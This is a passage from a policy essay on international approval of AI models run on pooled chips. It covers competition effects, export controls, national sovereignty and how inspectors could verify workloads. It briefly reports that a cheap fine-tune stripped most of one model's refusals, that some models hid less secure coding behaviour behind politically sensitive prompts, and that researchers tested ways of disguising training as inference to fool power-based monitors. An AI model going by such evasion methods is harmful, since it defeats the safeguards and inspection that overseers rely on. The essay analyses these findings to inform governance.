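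Officials could measure a model's persuasive ability without taking sides, for instance by testing how far conversations with it shift people's opinions. But success at persuasion may mean only that the model made a good argument, whereas success in the biology test is itself dangerous, because a working pathogen can kill people whatever its maker believes. To separate harmful persuasion from the ordinary kind, officials would have to decide which messages were false or which causes were illegitimate, and approval would again depend on viewpoint.

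A strictly neutral rule could also do great harm. China's filing requirement applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which on paper is a test of capability and not of viewpoint. The results that Liu and colleagues obtained from the Chinese models, averaged over all three settings, suggest what a dislike of mobilisation can look like in practice:

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
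|---|---|---|
| Express an opinion | 24% refused | 42% refused |
| Organise other people | 54% refused | 66% refused |

The models refused opponents more often, but they also refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. A rule that stopped everyone from organising would treat both sides equally but still protect whoever was already in power.

Rules about conduct would do less damage. A government can forbid anyone to impersonate real people, break into accounts or secretly run thousands of fake accounts, whether a person or a model writes the messages. Investigators can establish whether someone did these things without judging what the messages say, and the same model stays available for honest campaigns. But enforcement would often come late, perhaps after an election, and would be weak against a foreign state.

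An approval body should therefore leave persuasive ability out of its criteria unless researchers can show that a model overpowers people's judgement in a way that ordinary argument does not. Even then, officials would have to decide how much influence over voters is too much, and every government on the body would have its own power at stake.

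## Whether approval would protect established AI companies from rivals

Even if officials ignored models' politics, their decisions could change which companies sell AI. Companies with models already in service would keep earning money from them while new models waited for a decision. A review would cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one, so it would take a larger share of the small developer's income. If officials approved a new model for selected customers first, those customers could use it to compete against companies still waiting for access.

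### One review, two companies

Suppose a large provider and a start-up each finish a new model on the same day and apply to run it on pooled chips. The figures here are invented, and the example rests on four assumptions:

- The review takes six months and costs each developer $2 million.
- Each model becomes outdated 18 months after it is finished, so time spent waiting is time lost from sales.
- The large provider already earns $100 million a month from an approved model. The new one would raise that to $110 million.
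- The start-up has no other product. Its model would earn $3 million a month. It has $20 million in the bank and spends $2 million a month.

| | Large provider | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sales over 18 months without a review | $1,980 million | $54 million |
| Sales over 18 months with a review | $1,920 million | $36 million |
| Cost of the review | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total loss | $62 million | $20 million |
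| Loss as a share of sales without a review | 3% | 37% |

The large provider loses more money, so it also has reason to dislike slow reviews, but it keeps selling while it waits. The start-up earns nothing for six months and has $6 million left when the approval arrives. If the review took more than nine months, the start-up would run out of money before its first sale.

Waiting accounts for $18 million of the start-up's loss and the fee for only $2 million, so faster decisions would help it much more than waiving the fee. The example leaves out customers who sign long contracts with the large provider during those six months and are no longer available when the start-up can sell.

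### Evidence from medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes and reviews the riskiest most strictly. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved certain types of device into a less strict class. He compared these devices with similar ones whose class stayed the same, both before and after the change.

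Twelve of these changes moved a type of device, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, from the strictest class to the middle one. The number of companies submitting their first device rose by 600 per cent, from about one per decade for each type of device to about seven. Submissions of new devices rose by about 850 per cent among companies with the least experience of FDA delays, compared with 50 per cent among the most experienced.

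Established companies benefited too. Fiedler noted in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* that only about 30 per cent of the additional devices came from new entrants. So strict review had held back established companies' products as well as those of would-be competitors.

Rogers also examined lower-risk devices that moved from the middle class to the lightest, where a manufacturer generally only has to register its facility. New entry, measured by patents, rose by 72 per cent, and the price of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32 per cent. Serious accidents became less common, which Rogers attributes mainly to lawsuits, since companies could no longer defend themselves by pointing to their compliance with FDA rules. For the devices that left the strictest class, the safety results were too noisy to show whether harm increased.

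These were established products that the FDA had already judged suitable for lighter review. The results suggest that an approval body should leave the Ghanaian translation model alone, but they don't show that it could safely approve a frontier agent without close review. Lawsuits are also a poor substitute for review when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. Rogers found smaller safety gains among small companies, which can escape large claims through bankruptcy.

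Rogers cites a survey in which the middle tier of device review cost companies an average of $24 million and delayed their products by ten months. The start-up in the example could not pay that much or wait that long. Delay would probably hurt AI developers more than device makers, because models become outdated faster.

Novel products can take longer to approve. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* describes research by Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School using 30 years of FDA data. Novel devices spent about 34 per cent longer in review than the first similar device to follow, and smaller companies were less likely to go first. An AI company with an approved model and plenty of money could likewise let a start-up take an unfamiliar design through review, then submit its own version once officials knew what to look for.

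Defenders of approval reply that it can help newcomers by giving customers a reason to trust them. Rogers acknowledges this argument, but his results suggest the opposite for the devices he studied. The argument is more plausible for a medical chatbot from an unknown company, which a hospital might refuse to buy without some official assurance.

### Early access to Mythos

The most detailed evidence on early access comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million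 in usage credits, so for a time participants got a restricted model at little or no cost.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used public records of software flaws to compare 13 companies and organisations in the programme with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese companies, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, each disclosing about 36 more a month. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

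A bank choosing between two software suppliers would care about that difference. But Mosk measured security, not sales or market share. Anthropic did not choose the partners at random, and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules, so some of the gap may have other causes.

Mosk's clearest evidence about competition concerns independent researchers, who earn rewards for finding flaws in companies' software and did not have Mythos. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the partners' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many as before in other companies' software. The partners' early access to Mythos took away part of these researchers' market but did not drive them out of business.

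Anthropic had a good security reason for starting with large companies. Billions of people depend on their software, and attackers could have used the same model to break into it. A lottery would have been fairer to competitors but worse for the public. But even a sound decision can give the chosen companies a commercial advantage.

Wider access reduced the advantage of those who had it early. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants from more than 15 countries, and in October Anthropic opened three levels of access that security teams could apply for. The preview of GPT-5.6 lasted only 13 days, so its 20 or so customers had little time to get ahead.

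Competition further reduced the Glasswing partners' lead. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported in November that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. An American developer had concluded this in September, five months after Glasswing launched. An approval body that controlled most of the suitable chips could have kept Zhipu's model off them. That might have prevented attacks, but it would also have prolonged the partners' lead.

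### The proposal to exclude Chinese models

The same report argues for keeping Chinese open-weight models out of sensitive American work. The Republican chairs of the two committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published it on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. Its main proposals, as listed in Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), are that Congress bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, set a standard for tracing where models come from, and support an American open-weight alternative. Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the report, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), adds that the ban would include a narrow waiver process.

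The proposal is not yet law, but the government has taken a smaller step in the same direction. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

The chairs have a serious security argument. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, so customers may not know where it came from. Ordinary tests may also miss hidden behaviour. Bot Mutiny describes research, cited in the report, that found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A power grid operator could reasonably refuse to take that risk, even if the model had passed every standard test.

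Waiting could be expensive too. Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks, years after a House committee had warned about the equipment. Replacing AI models might be easier in most cases. DoorDash, which had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, told the committees that it could switch most uses to other models almost immediately, though one model embedded in a larger system might take up to six months to replace.

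The chairs cite breaches at South Korean banks by an attacker who reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This evidence supports the proposal less well, because a rule for federal contractors would not stop an attacker from downloading the same tool.

The chairs also have openly commercial aims. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the committees examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that in September lawmakers were advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

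The security argument could still be correct. The American developer that tested Zhipu's model had a commercial interest in the result, but a federal standards agency also rated the model the most capable open-weight system at hacking. The chairs acknowledged in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) that companies may choose these models for their abilities, lower cost and ease of customisation. Whatever the motive, excluding these models would remove some of the cheapest competitors to American companies.

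A rule based on security should treat two models with the same flaw alike, and it should let an excluded model back in once its operator fixes the flaw. A ban by country of origin does neither unless officials grant waivers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes an alternative the Trump administration considered in 2025, which would have let American companies host Chinese models if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. This would have addressed security breaches directly, but Microsoft could accept that liability far more easily than a small hosting company could.

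Commercial concerns can also make a government more lenient. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition, since many of the best open models are Chinese.

### Who would apply for an open-weight model

A company that keeps its weights private would apply for approval itself. The Swiss universities that built Apertus gave the weights away, so they would gain little from paying for a review. Swisscom, Public AI or the hospital group could apply instead, but each would prefer one of the others to pay. If the approval covered the weights wherever they ran, the first applicant would pay for a review that everyone could use. If it covered only the applicant's service, officials would review the same weights again for each new applicant.

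*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and separately certifies the production of copies. An approval body for AI could split its review in a similar way, examining a set of weights once, at public expense if the model were widely used, and then checking each operator more briefly.

Modified models are a harder case for approval. Airbnb uses modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. If every change to the weights needed a new six-month review, companies like these would have to choose between using outdated models and buying from a supplier of closed models, which could spread the cost of one review over millions of customers.

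But exempting all modifications would be dangerous, because an approved model could be changed greatly and cheaply. Bot Mutiny reports that a modification costing an estimated $4,400 cut the rate at which Zhipu's model refused harmful requests from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

The approval body could instead test the original model with its safeguards removed. If the model was still safe enough, ordinary customisation could go ahead without another review, and only substantial further training would need one. However, a closed model could pass because customers cannot remove its safeguards, while an equally capable open-weight model failed. The different results would reflect a real difference in risk, but they would reserve the most capable part of the market for companies that keep their weights private.

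### Faster and cheaper reviews

Automatic approval below a capability level would spare most small developers the wait. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) discusses scaling developers' duties to a model's training compute or its capability. With a threshold based on either measure, the translation model and most customised support chatbots could start at once. A start-up whose model competed with the leading ones would still have to wait for approval.

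A deadline would help that start-up most. A one-month review would cut its loss in the example from $20 million to $5 million. But officials also need a rule for missed deadlines. If a late decision counted as approval, a dangerous model could be approved because the office was short of staff. If it counted as refusal, the deadline would not help the start-up. Provisional approval, with limits on the number of users and close monitoring, might be a tolerable compromise for models that had passed the initial tests.

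Sharing the cost of testing would remove a smaller obstacle. The approval body could base its fees on developers' revenue, or developers could split the cost of common tests, though *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fear of antitrust action may discourage them from working together. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes licensing several private regulators that would compete for AI companies' business, which could shorten queues. But it concedes that some of the regulators' experts would probably come from the AI industry and might have a financial stake in it. A start-up might have to show its unreleased model to people who own shares in its rivals.

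Supporters of approval can also point out that a few companies already dominate the market for the most advanced models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* cites a 2024 RAND study which found that this market has features of a natural monopoly, meaning that one large supplier may be able to serve it more cheaply than several small ones. A $2 million review is unlikely to deter a developer that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

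Leading companies can also disadvantage rivals without an approval body's help. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how a company that sells access to its AI could shut out customers whose products compete with its own. Under the model's assumptions, Google and OpenAI are in the best position to do this. The paper also finds an elevated risk in coding tools, where Anthropic's Claude Code competes with products that depend on Anthropic's API.

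Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, became less dependent on suppliers that are also its competitors by building on Moonshot's weights. Approval would add little to the cost of entering the frontier market, which is already prohibitive for almost everyone, but it could add a lot to the cost of adapting an open-weight model, which a small company can still afford. Its effect on competition would therefore depend less on the fee than on where officials set the threshold for automatic approval and how they treated modified weights.

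## Whether states should decide for their own populations

Countries would disagree about approval thresholds and much else. One health ministry might welcome a chatbot that advises on antibiotics because its rural clinics have no doctors. Another might ban the same chatbot because it recommends drugs that local pharmacies may not sell. Defenders of national sovereignty argue that each government should make this choice for its own population, as it does when it licenses medicines, broadcasters and casinos. People who dislike the result can at least put pressure on the officials responsible, whereas a patient in Jakarta has no such influence over an international approval body or the foreign governments that control it.

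The sovereignty argument holds even if an international body would make better decisions, because it concerns who has the right to decide. But it protects governments more reliably than it protects the people they govern. A president who bans a chatbot for criticising him can also appeal to sovereignty, and his citizens lose their choice just as they would if a foreigner had made the decision.

### Denied a permitted model, or served a forbidden one

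Suppose Ghana permits the hospital group's medical chatbot, but a foreign official stops the site near Zurich from running it. Ghanaian clinics then lose a service that their own government allows. If Indonesia forbids the chatbot but the site serves Indonesian patients anyway, the population gets a service that its government has rejected.

Indonesia can, without anyone's help, forbid clinics to buy the chatbot, fine a provider that has a local office and order internet companies to block the website. Determined people get around such blocks, but a hospital probably wouldn't try because it could lose its licence.

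Ghana is in a much weaker position, because no Ghanaian law can make a foreign data centre run a model. Ghana needs a supplier that will keep serving it, or its own chips and a model it is free to run. Even its own chips and model might not be enough if an approval body controlled every large site, including those in Ghana.

### How governments reacted to the June shutdown

In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, which put many countries in Ghana's position. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

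Politicians abroad took the shutdown as proof that their countries were too dependent on the United States. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and candidate for president in 2027, warned that such a nation "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Bracy quotes both in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Carns probably exaggerated the immediate harm, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed online, but it was reasonable to worry about what a longer or wider shutdown would do.

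The European Commission used milder language, warning on 14 June that measures of this kind "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026) reported a spokesman as saying that officials were examining the practical consequences for European users. The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She urged the swift adoption of measures to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

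Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Taken literally, this would rule out any international approval body, because such a body could hinder access to a model by refusing it. But Carney was talking about dependence on one country, and may not object to a refusal that Canada had helped to make.

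The shutdown gave Virkkunen and Carney a vivid argument for their main policies, which the EU and Canada had already announced. At the start of June, the Commission proposed a technological sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's capacity in semiconductors, AI, cloud computing and open-source software. Canada's national AI strategy, also published before 12 June, promised new alliances among like-minded countries so that Canadians would have a choice of AI tools. Chan describes a related Canadian plan, also from early June, to help such countries develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies.

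At a G7 lunch on 17 June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada was in favour, but the meeting produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). G7 leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to unnamed sources in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Such a deal would help Canada and France, but Ghana and Indonesia are not in the G7, and Washington would presumably still choose the partners and could drop one later.

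On 25 June the United States announced an expansion of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI and its supply chains (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). The group was formed in December 2025, so it was not a response to the shutdown, but it is unclear whether officials had planned the expansion before 12 June. Pax Silica differs from the European and Canadian plans for addressing the worry about dependence because it ties its members more closely to the United States.

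Plans for "sovereign AI" depend on a country being able to use the chips and models it owns, which an approved-model list could prevent. Switzerland did roughly what advocates of sovereign AI recommend when it built the model Apertus. If an approval body had the membership that Scher and colleagues propose, the Swiss could still need American and Chinese consent to run Apertus on their own supercomputer.

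### What current rules do about remote use

Most foreign users of an AI service access it remotely. The United States and China have recently taken nearly opposite approaches to this access.

For years American export law mostly did not restrict the remote use of computing power and software. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau also held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it. The June letter to Anthropic is hard to reconcile with this position on software. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows the bureau's earlier position on cloud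 computing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to such a data centre needs a licence. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

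The bureau wants to stop Chinese companies from running, as well as training, advanced models on these chips. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Under this rule, whether a data centre needs American permission depends on where its customer has its headquarters. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Brazil to run a chatbot for Brazilian patients, the data centre needs permission, even if Brazil's government has invited the company in. It apparently doesn't need permission if a Brazilian hospital downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on rented chips.

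A separate part of the rule restricts chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. An Indonesian company now needs an American licence to get advanced chips for its own AI service, while an American company that builds a data centre nearby is exempt if the required reports are filed. This makes it easier for Indonesia to get AI services from an American company than to build its own, though the bureau may have good evidence of smuggling.

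China's draft export controls apply to AI models themselves. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. The ban would cover the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

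In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview published by the state broadcaster, China's commerce ministry said its treatment of foreign use would depend on whether restricted technology leaves the country. A company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad is exporting the technology and needs a licence, though approval would be automatic in lower-risk cases, such as installation on the company's own overseas cloud. Letting foreigners use the model through a website, app or API does not count as exporting it. Technology that is already public, for instance through an open-source release, would fall outside the controls.

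The two approaches give different results for a restricted Chinese model with users in Brazil:

| How Brazilians use the model | US remote-access rule | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Through a website run from China | Outside the rule, though older rules restrict chip sales to China | No licence |
| Through a Chinese company's service on 1,000 rented H100s in Brazil | Licence | Licence |
| On a Brazilian company's own servers, after the Chinese developer installs it there | Apparently outside the rule | Licence |

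The United States and China are each protecting their own advantage. American companies design the best chips, so the United States restricts access to computing. The November rule also formally removed a never-enforced American control on exporting some models' weights. China has strong models that it does not want foreigners to copy, but its companies earn money when foreigners use them. Neither government gives the importing country a say in whether its people get the service.

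The Chinese exemption for remote use may not last. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministry can still change it. In July, Chinese authorities talked with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A country that replaced American services with Chinese ones would depend on the Chinese government's decisions instead of the American government's.

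The exemption also fits poorly with the ministry's safety argument. The draft restricts technology that uses AI to find software flaws, partly because criminals could misuse it. But a foreign hacker could use a restricted model through an API without this counting as an export. The provider can watch for suspicious requests and close the account, which it could not do if the hacker had a copy of the weights. The distinction therefore has some value for safety, but more for protecting trade secrets.

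### Harm that crosses borders

The sovereignty argument works well for a model whose effects stay with the people who use it. If Ghana approves a chatbot that gives poor advice about malaria, Ghanaians bear the consequences and can blame their government. The argument works less well for a model that is good at hacking, because criminals in one country could use it to shut down hospitals in another, even if the second country had banned the model.

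The US and China both justify their recent export rules partly by dangers like this. The US rule lists more effective weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among its reasons, and China's ministry cites software that can write and alter malicious code by itself. Both governments also had commercial and strategic motives, but neither treats AI as a purely domestic matter.

National approval can fail even when every government is honest and competent. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model would bring country A $10 billion a year, and A's officials expect it to cause $4 billion of damage at home and $20 billion abroad. If they count only the effects on their own population, they will approve it. A country could even attract business by approving models that others refuse. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy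 with a tax haven.

Some international authority is justified, but only over models that can do serious damage across borders. Harms such as a mistranslated drug label or an offensive joke don't qualify. But governments will be tempted to stretch the category. The US rule includes "weaponized disinformation" among its threats, and a government that dislikes foreign criticism could apply that label to almost any political chatbot. An international rule would therefore need a short, closed list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons and autonomous hacking.

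### Three ways to divide the authority

Governments could give one international body the final decision on every model. They could decide separately but agree never to approve a model that fails a common minimum standard. Or they could each run their own approval system and have an international agency certify that each system is good enough.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes the third arrangement. National regulators would use independent tests to decide whether potentially high-risk models may be released, and could first demand more tests or stronger safeguards. An international agency would develop common standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. States without a certified system could not import large quantities of the most advanced chips. Belfield expects this threat to be effective because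 chips become outdated too quickly for a country to rely on a stockpile.

Belfield's plan is mainly for models trained with about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or more, around 16 times as much as Apertus. To compare the three arrangements, suppose the hospital group has rebuilt the medical chatbot on a model of that size and that the chatbot runs in Switzerland. Ghana permits it, but Indonesia refuses it because it recommends drugs that are illegal there.

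| | Ghanaian clinics | Indonesian clinics |
|---|---|---|
| One international decision | Get the chatbot only if the body approves it | Could reach it if the body approves it, unless Indonesia blocks it |
| National decisions above a common minimum | Get it if it meets the minimum and Switzerland will host it | Indonesia can forbid it |
| Certified national systems | Get it if the Swiss regulator releases it | Indonesia can forbid it |

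If one international body decides, it has to approve or refuse the chatbot for a site that serves both Ghana and Indonesia. If it refuses because of a dispute about Indonesian drug law, Ghana loses a chatbot it wanted. If it approves, Indonesia has to keep the chatbot out by itself. Giving every member a veto would make matters worse, because the strictest government would then decide for everyone. The body could approve the chatbot for Ghana and refuse it for Indonesia, but it would then do little more than pass on each government's decision.

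A single decision is much more useful if Indonesia objects because its scientists found that the chatbot helps people grow a dangerous bacterium. One refusal would stop the chatbot at every monitored site, so the hospital group could not move it to a more lenient country. But if the decision were wrong, no other government could correct it for its own people.

Under this approach, all states apply a common minimum standard, and each makes any further decisions for itself. The chatbot meets the standard because drug licensing is not on the list of cross-border dangers, so Ghana can keep it and Indonesia can ban it.

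It is less obvious whether the Swiss site should have to enforce the Indonesian ban. The hospital group knows which clinics it has contracts with, so it could easily disconnect the Indonesian ones. The operator of a public chatbot would have to estimate each user's location, which users can disguise. Enforcing every foreign ban would also involve the pool in censorship. If a government banned a chatbot for discussing corruption, the Swiss site would have to cut off users in that country. Indonesia can punish its own clinics for breaking its law, so I would leave enforcement to Indonesia except where a model fails the common minimum.

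This arrangement also gives Switzerland power, although nobody intended it to. If the Swiss government stopped hosting the chatbot, Ghana's permission would have little effect until the hospital group found another site. States are unlikely to promise to host every model that meets the minimum, but they might agree to give notice before they stop hosting one, so that clinics have time to move to another host.

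Deciding whether a model meets the minimum is harder. If Indonesian scientists found that the chatbot helped with bacteria and Swiss testers found that it didn't, the two governments would need a referee. A referee that could suspend a model during the dispute would close most of the gap that purely national approval leaves. It would also have much the same power as a single international body, but only over the dangers on the list.

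Under certified national systems, the Swiss regulator would probably decide on the chatbot, because Belfield writes about models that companies train in a country or that its own companies develop. Ghana and Indonesia would have no formal part in the decision. Indonesia could still ban the chatbot at home, and could complain to the agency if it thought the Swiss tests were careless.

The agency's main sanction, withdrawing a country's certification, is badly suited to an urgent case. If Switzerland lost its certification, it could no longer import advanced chips, but the chatbot would keep running on the chips already there. The sanction would also hurt every other Swiss AI project and the foreign clinics that depend on them. It gives governments a reason to maintain competent regulators over many years, but the agency would need a separate power of suspension to stop one dangerous model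 quickly.

Belfield contrasts this agency with a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues, in which an international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, as in civil aviation. Belfield's agency would also monitor individual companies and data centres, and might eventually inspect them. He sees the difference as one of degree. Inspections could take a long time to arrange. The International Atomic Energy Agency settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, some 13 years after its founding.

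He also acknowledges that his plan could create a hierarchy of states, as critics often say the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. The countries that control the chip supply chain, which he lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, would have far more influence than those that only buy chips. He thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent this. He considers an agency made up of US allies more likely at first than one that includes China, in which case its standards would not apply to a model hosted in China.

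Belfield replies that chip export controls already divide the world, and that his plan would at least give excluded countries a way back in. The November rule strengthens this reply. The Commerce Department says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. Indonesia has to satisfy American officials, and no international agency judges whether it has done enough. A published standard and a neutral inspector would be an improvement, even if the countries that make the chips still had the most power.

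For the medical chatbot, national decisions above a common minimum give the best result, because Ghana and Indonesia can disagree about drugs without either deciding for the other. This arrangement depends on keeping the minimum narrow. If two powerful governments alone could add to the list of dangers it covers, they could gradually replace national decisions with a single international one. Any addition should need the consent of a broad majority of member states, including those that host no chips and only use the services.

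## What inspectors could learn about a running model

Inspectors have to find out whether sites with pooled chips obey the rules, whichever governments write them. They could ask whether a job is training or inference, which model is running, what people use it for and who those people are. A rule that only distinguishes training from inference reveals the least about users, if inspectors can check it without learning the rest.

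### Power use and data flow

A chip draws more current while it calculates than while it waits for data, so its power use follows a pattern that depends on the job. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current of a single Nvidia H200 chip 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A detector hardened against such attempts detected at least 99 per cent of the training for three of the four methods.

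An inspector with this kind of sensor would learn that a chip near Zurich was answering questions, but not which model it was running or what a patient had asked, so the method discloses very little about users. It is still at an early stage, having been shown with a sensor on one chip in a laboratory rather than a meter on a data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test of five jobs that were not training but used power in a similar rhythm, and all five were wrongly classified as training. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a site that inspectors cannot verify must shut down, so a false alarm could take a lawful chatbot offline unless inspectors had a second way to check.

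Researchers are now trying to use the same measurements to check an operator's declarations. The recordings behind *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), made on another H200, include training hidden inside declared inference. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become more alike, which would make them harder to tell apart from the outside.

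Limits on data flow make large training runs impractical instead of detecting them. Engineers group the chips into pods, with fast connections inside each pod and a slow connection to everything else. Inspectors then check the cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a 128-chip pod whose outside connection can carry the text of answers but not the data that pods exchange in training. The aim is to make a large training run take about 100 times as long.

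A worked example shows why there is room for such a limit. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters (another word for weights) across many pods of 128 chips, and later uses one pod to answer questions. The example assumes that:

- each pod holds a full copy of the model, and after every training step it sends out one uncompressed two-byte correction for each weight;
- a training step takes 10 seconds;
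- when answering, each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, a rate that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use for a large cluster;
- a token takes four bytes, plus about 200 bytes of packaging if the service sends the answer word by word.

| Data leaving the pod | Training | Answering, text only | Answering, with packaging |
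|---|---|---|---|
| Per step or 500-token answer | 200 GB | 2 kB | About 100 kB |
| Per second | 20 GB | 1 MB | About 52 MB |

One training step sends out as much data as roughly 2 million packaged answers. If inspectors capped the outside connection at 100 MB a second, the chatbot would still have almost twice the bandwidth it needed, but sending the corrections from one training step would take 2,000 seconds, so a 10-second step would last more than half an hour.

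The cap reveals nothing about users, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it achievable with minor changes to existing technology. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such limits. But the margin is much smaller for a model that produces video, because it sends out far more data than one that produces text. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), newer training methods also weaken the approach because they produce comparable models with less communication between chips.

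A pod can also train a model by itself. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 128 H100 chips would take nine days to reach the group's limit on post-training and three months to reach its general ceiling. A cap on data flow therefore suits an agreement aimed at training runs on thousands of chips. An agreement with ceilings as low as the group's would need smaller pods or other checks inside each pod, but very small pods run large models slowly.

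### Re-running a sample of jobs

Inspectors can learn more than the type of job by repeating part of it. The operator declares which model it ran and keeps the prompts, answers and settings. Inspectors choose some of the records at random, run the same prompts through the declared model on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster for this purpose. The inspectors would supply and secure the machines, and the operator would control what information left the building.

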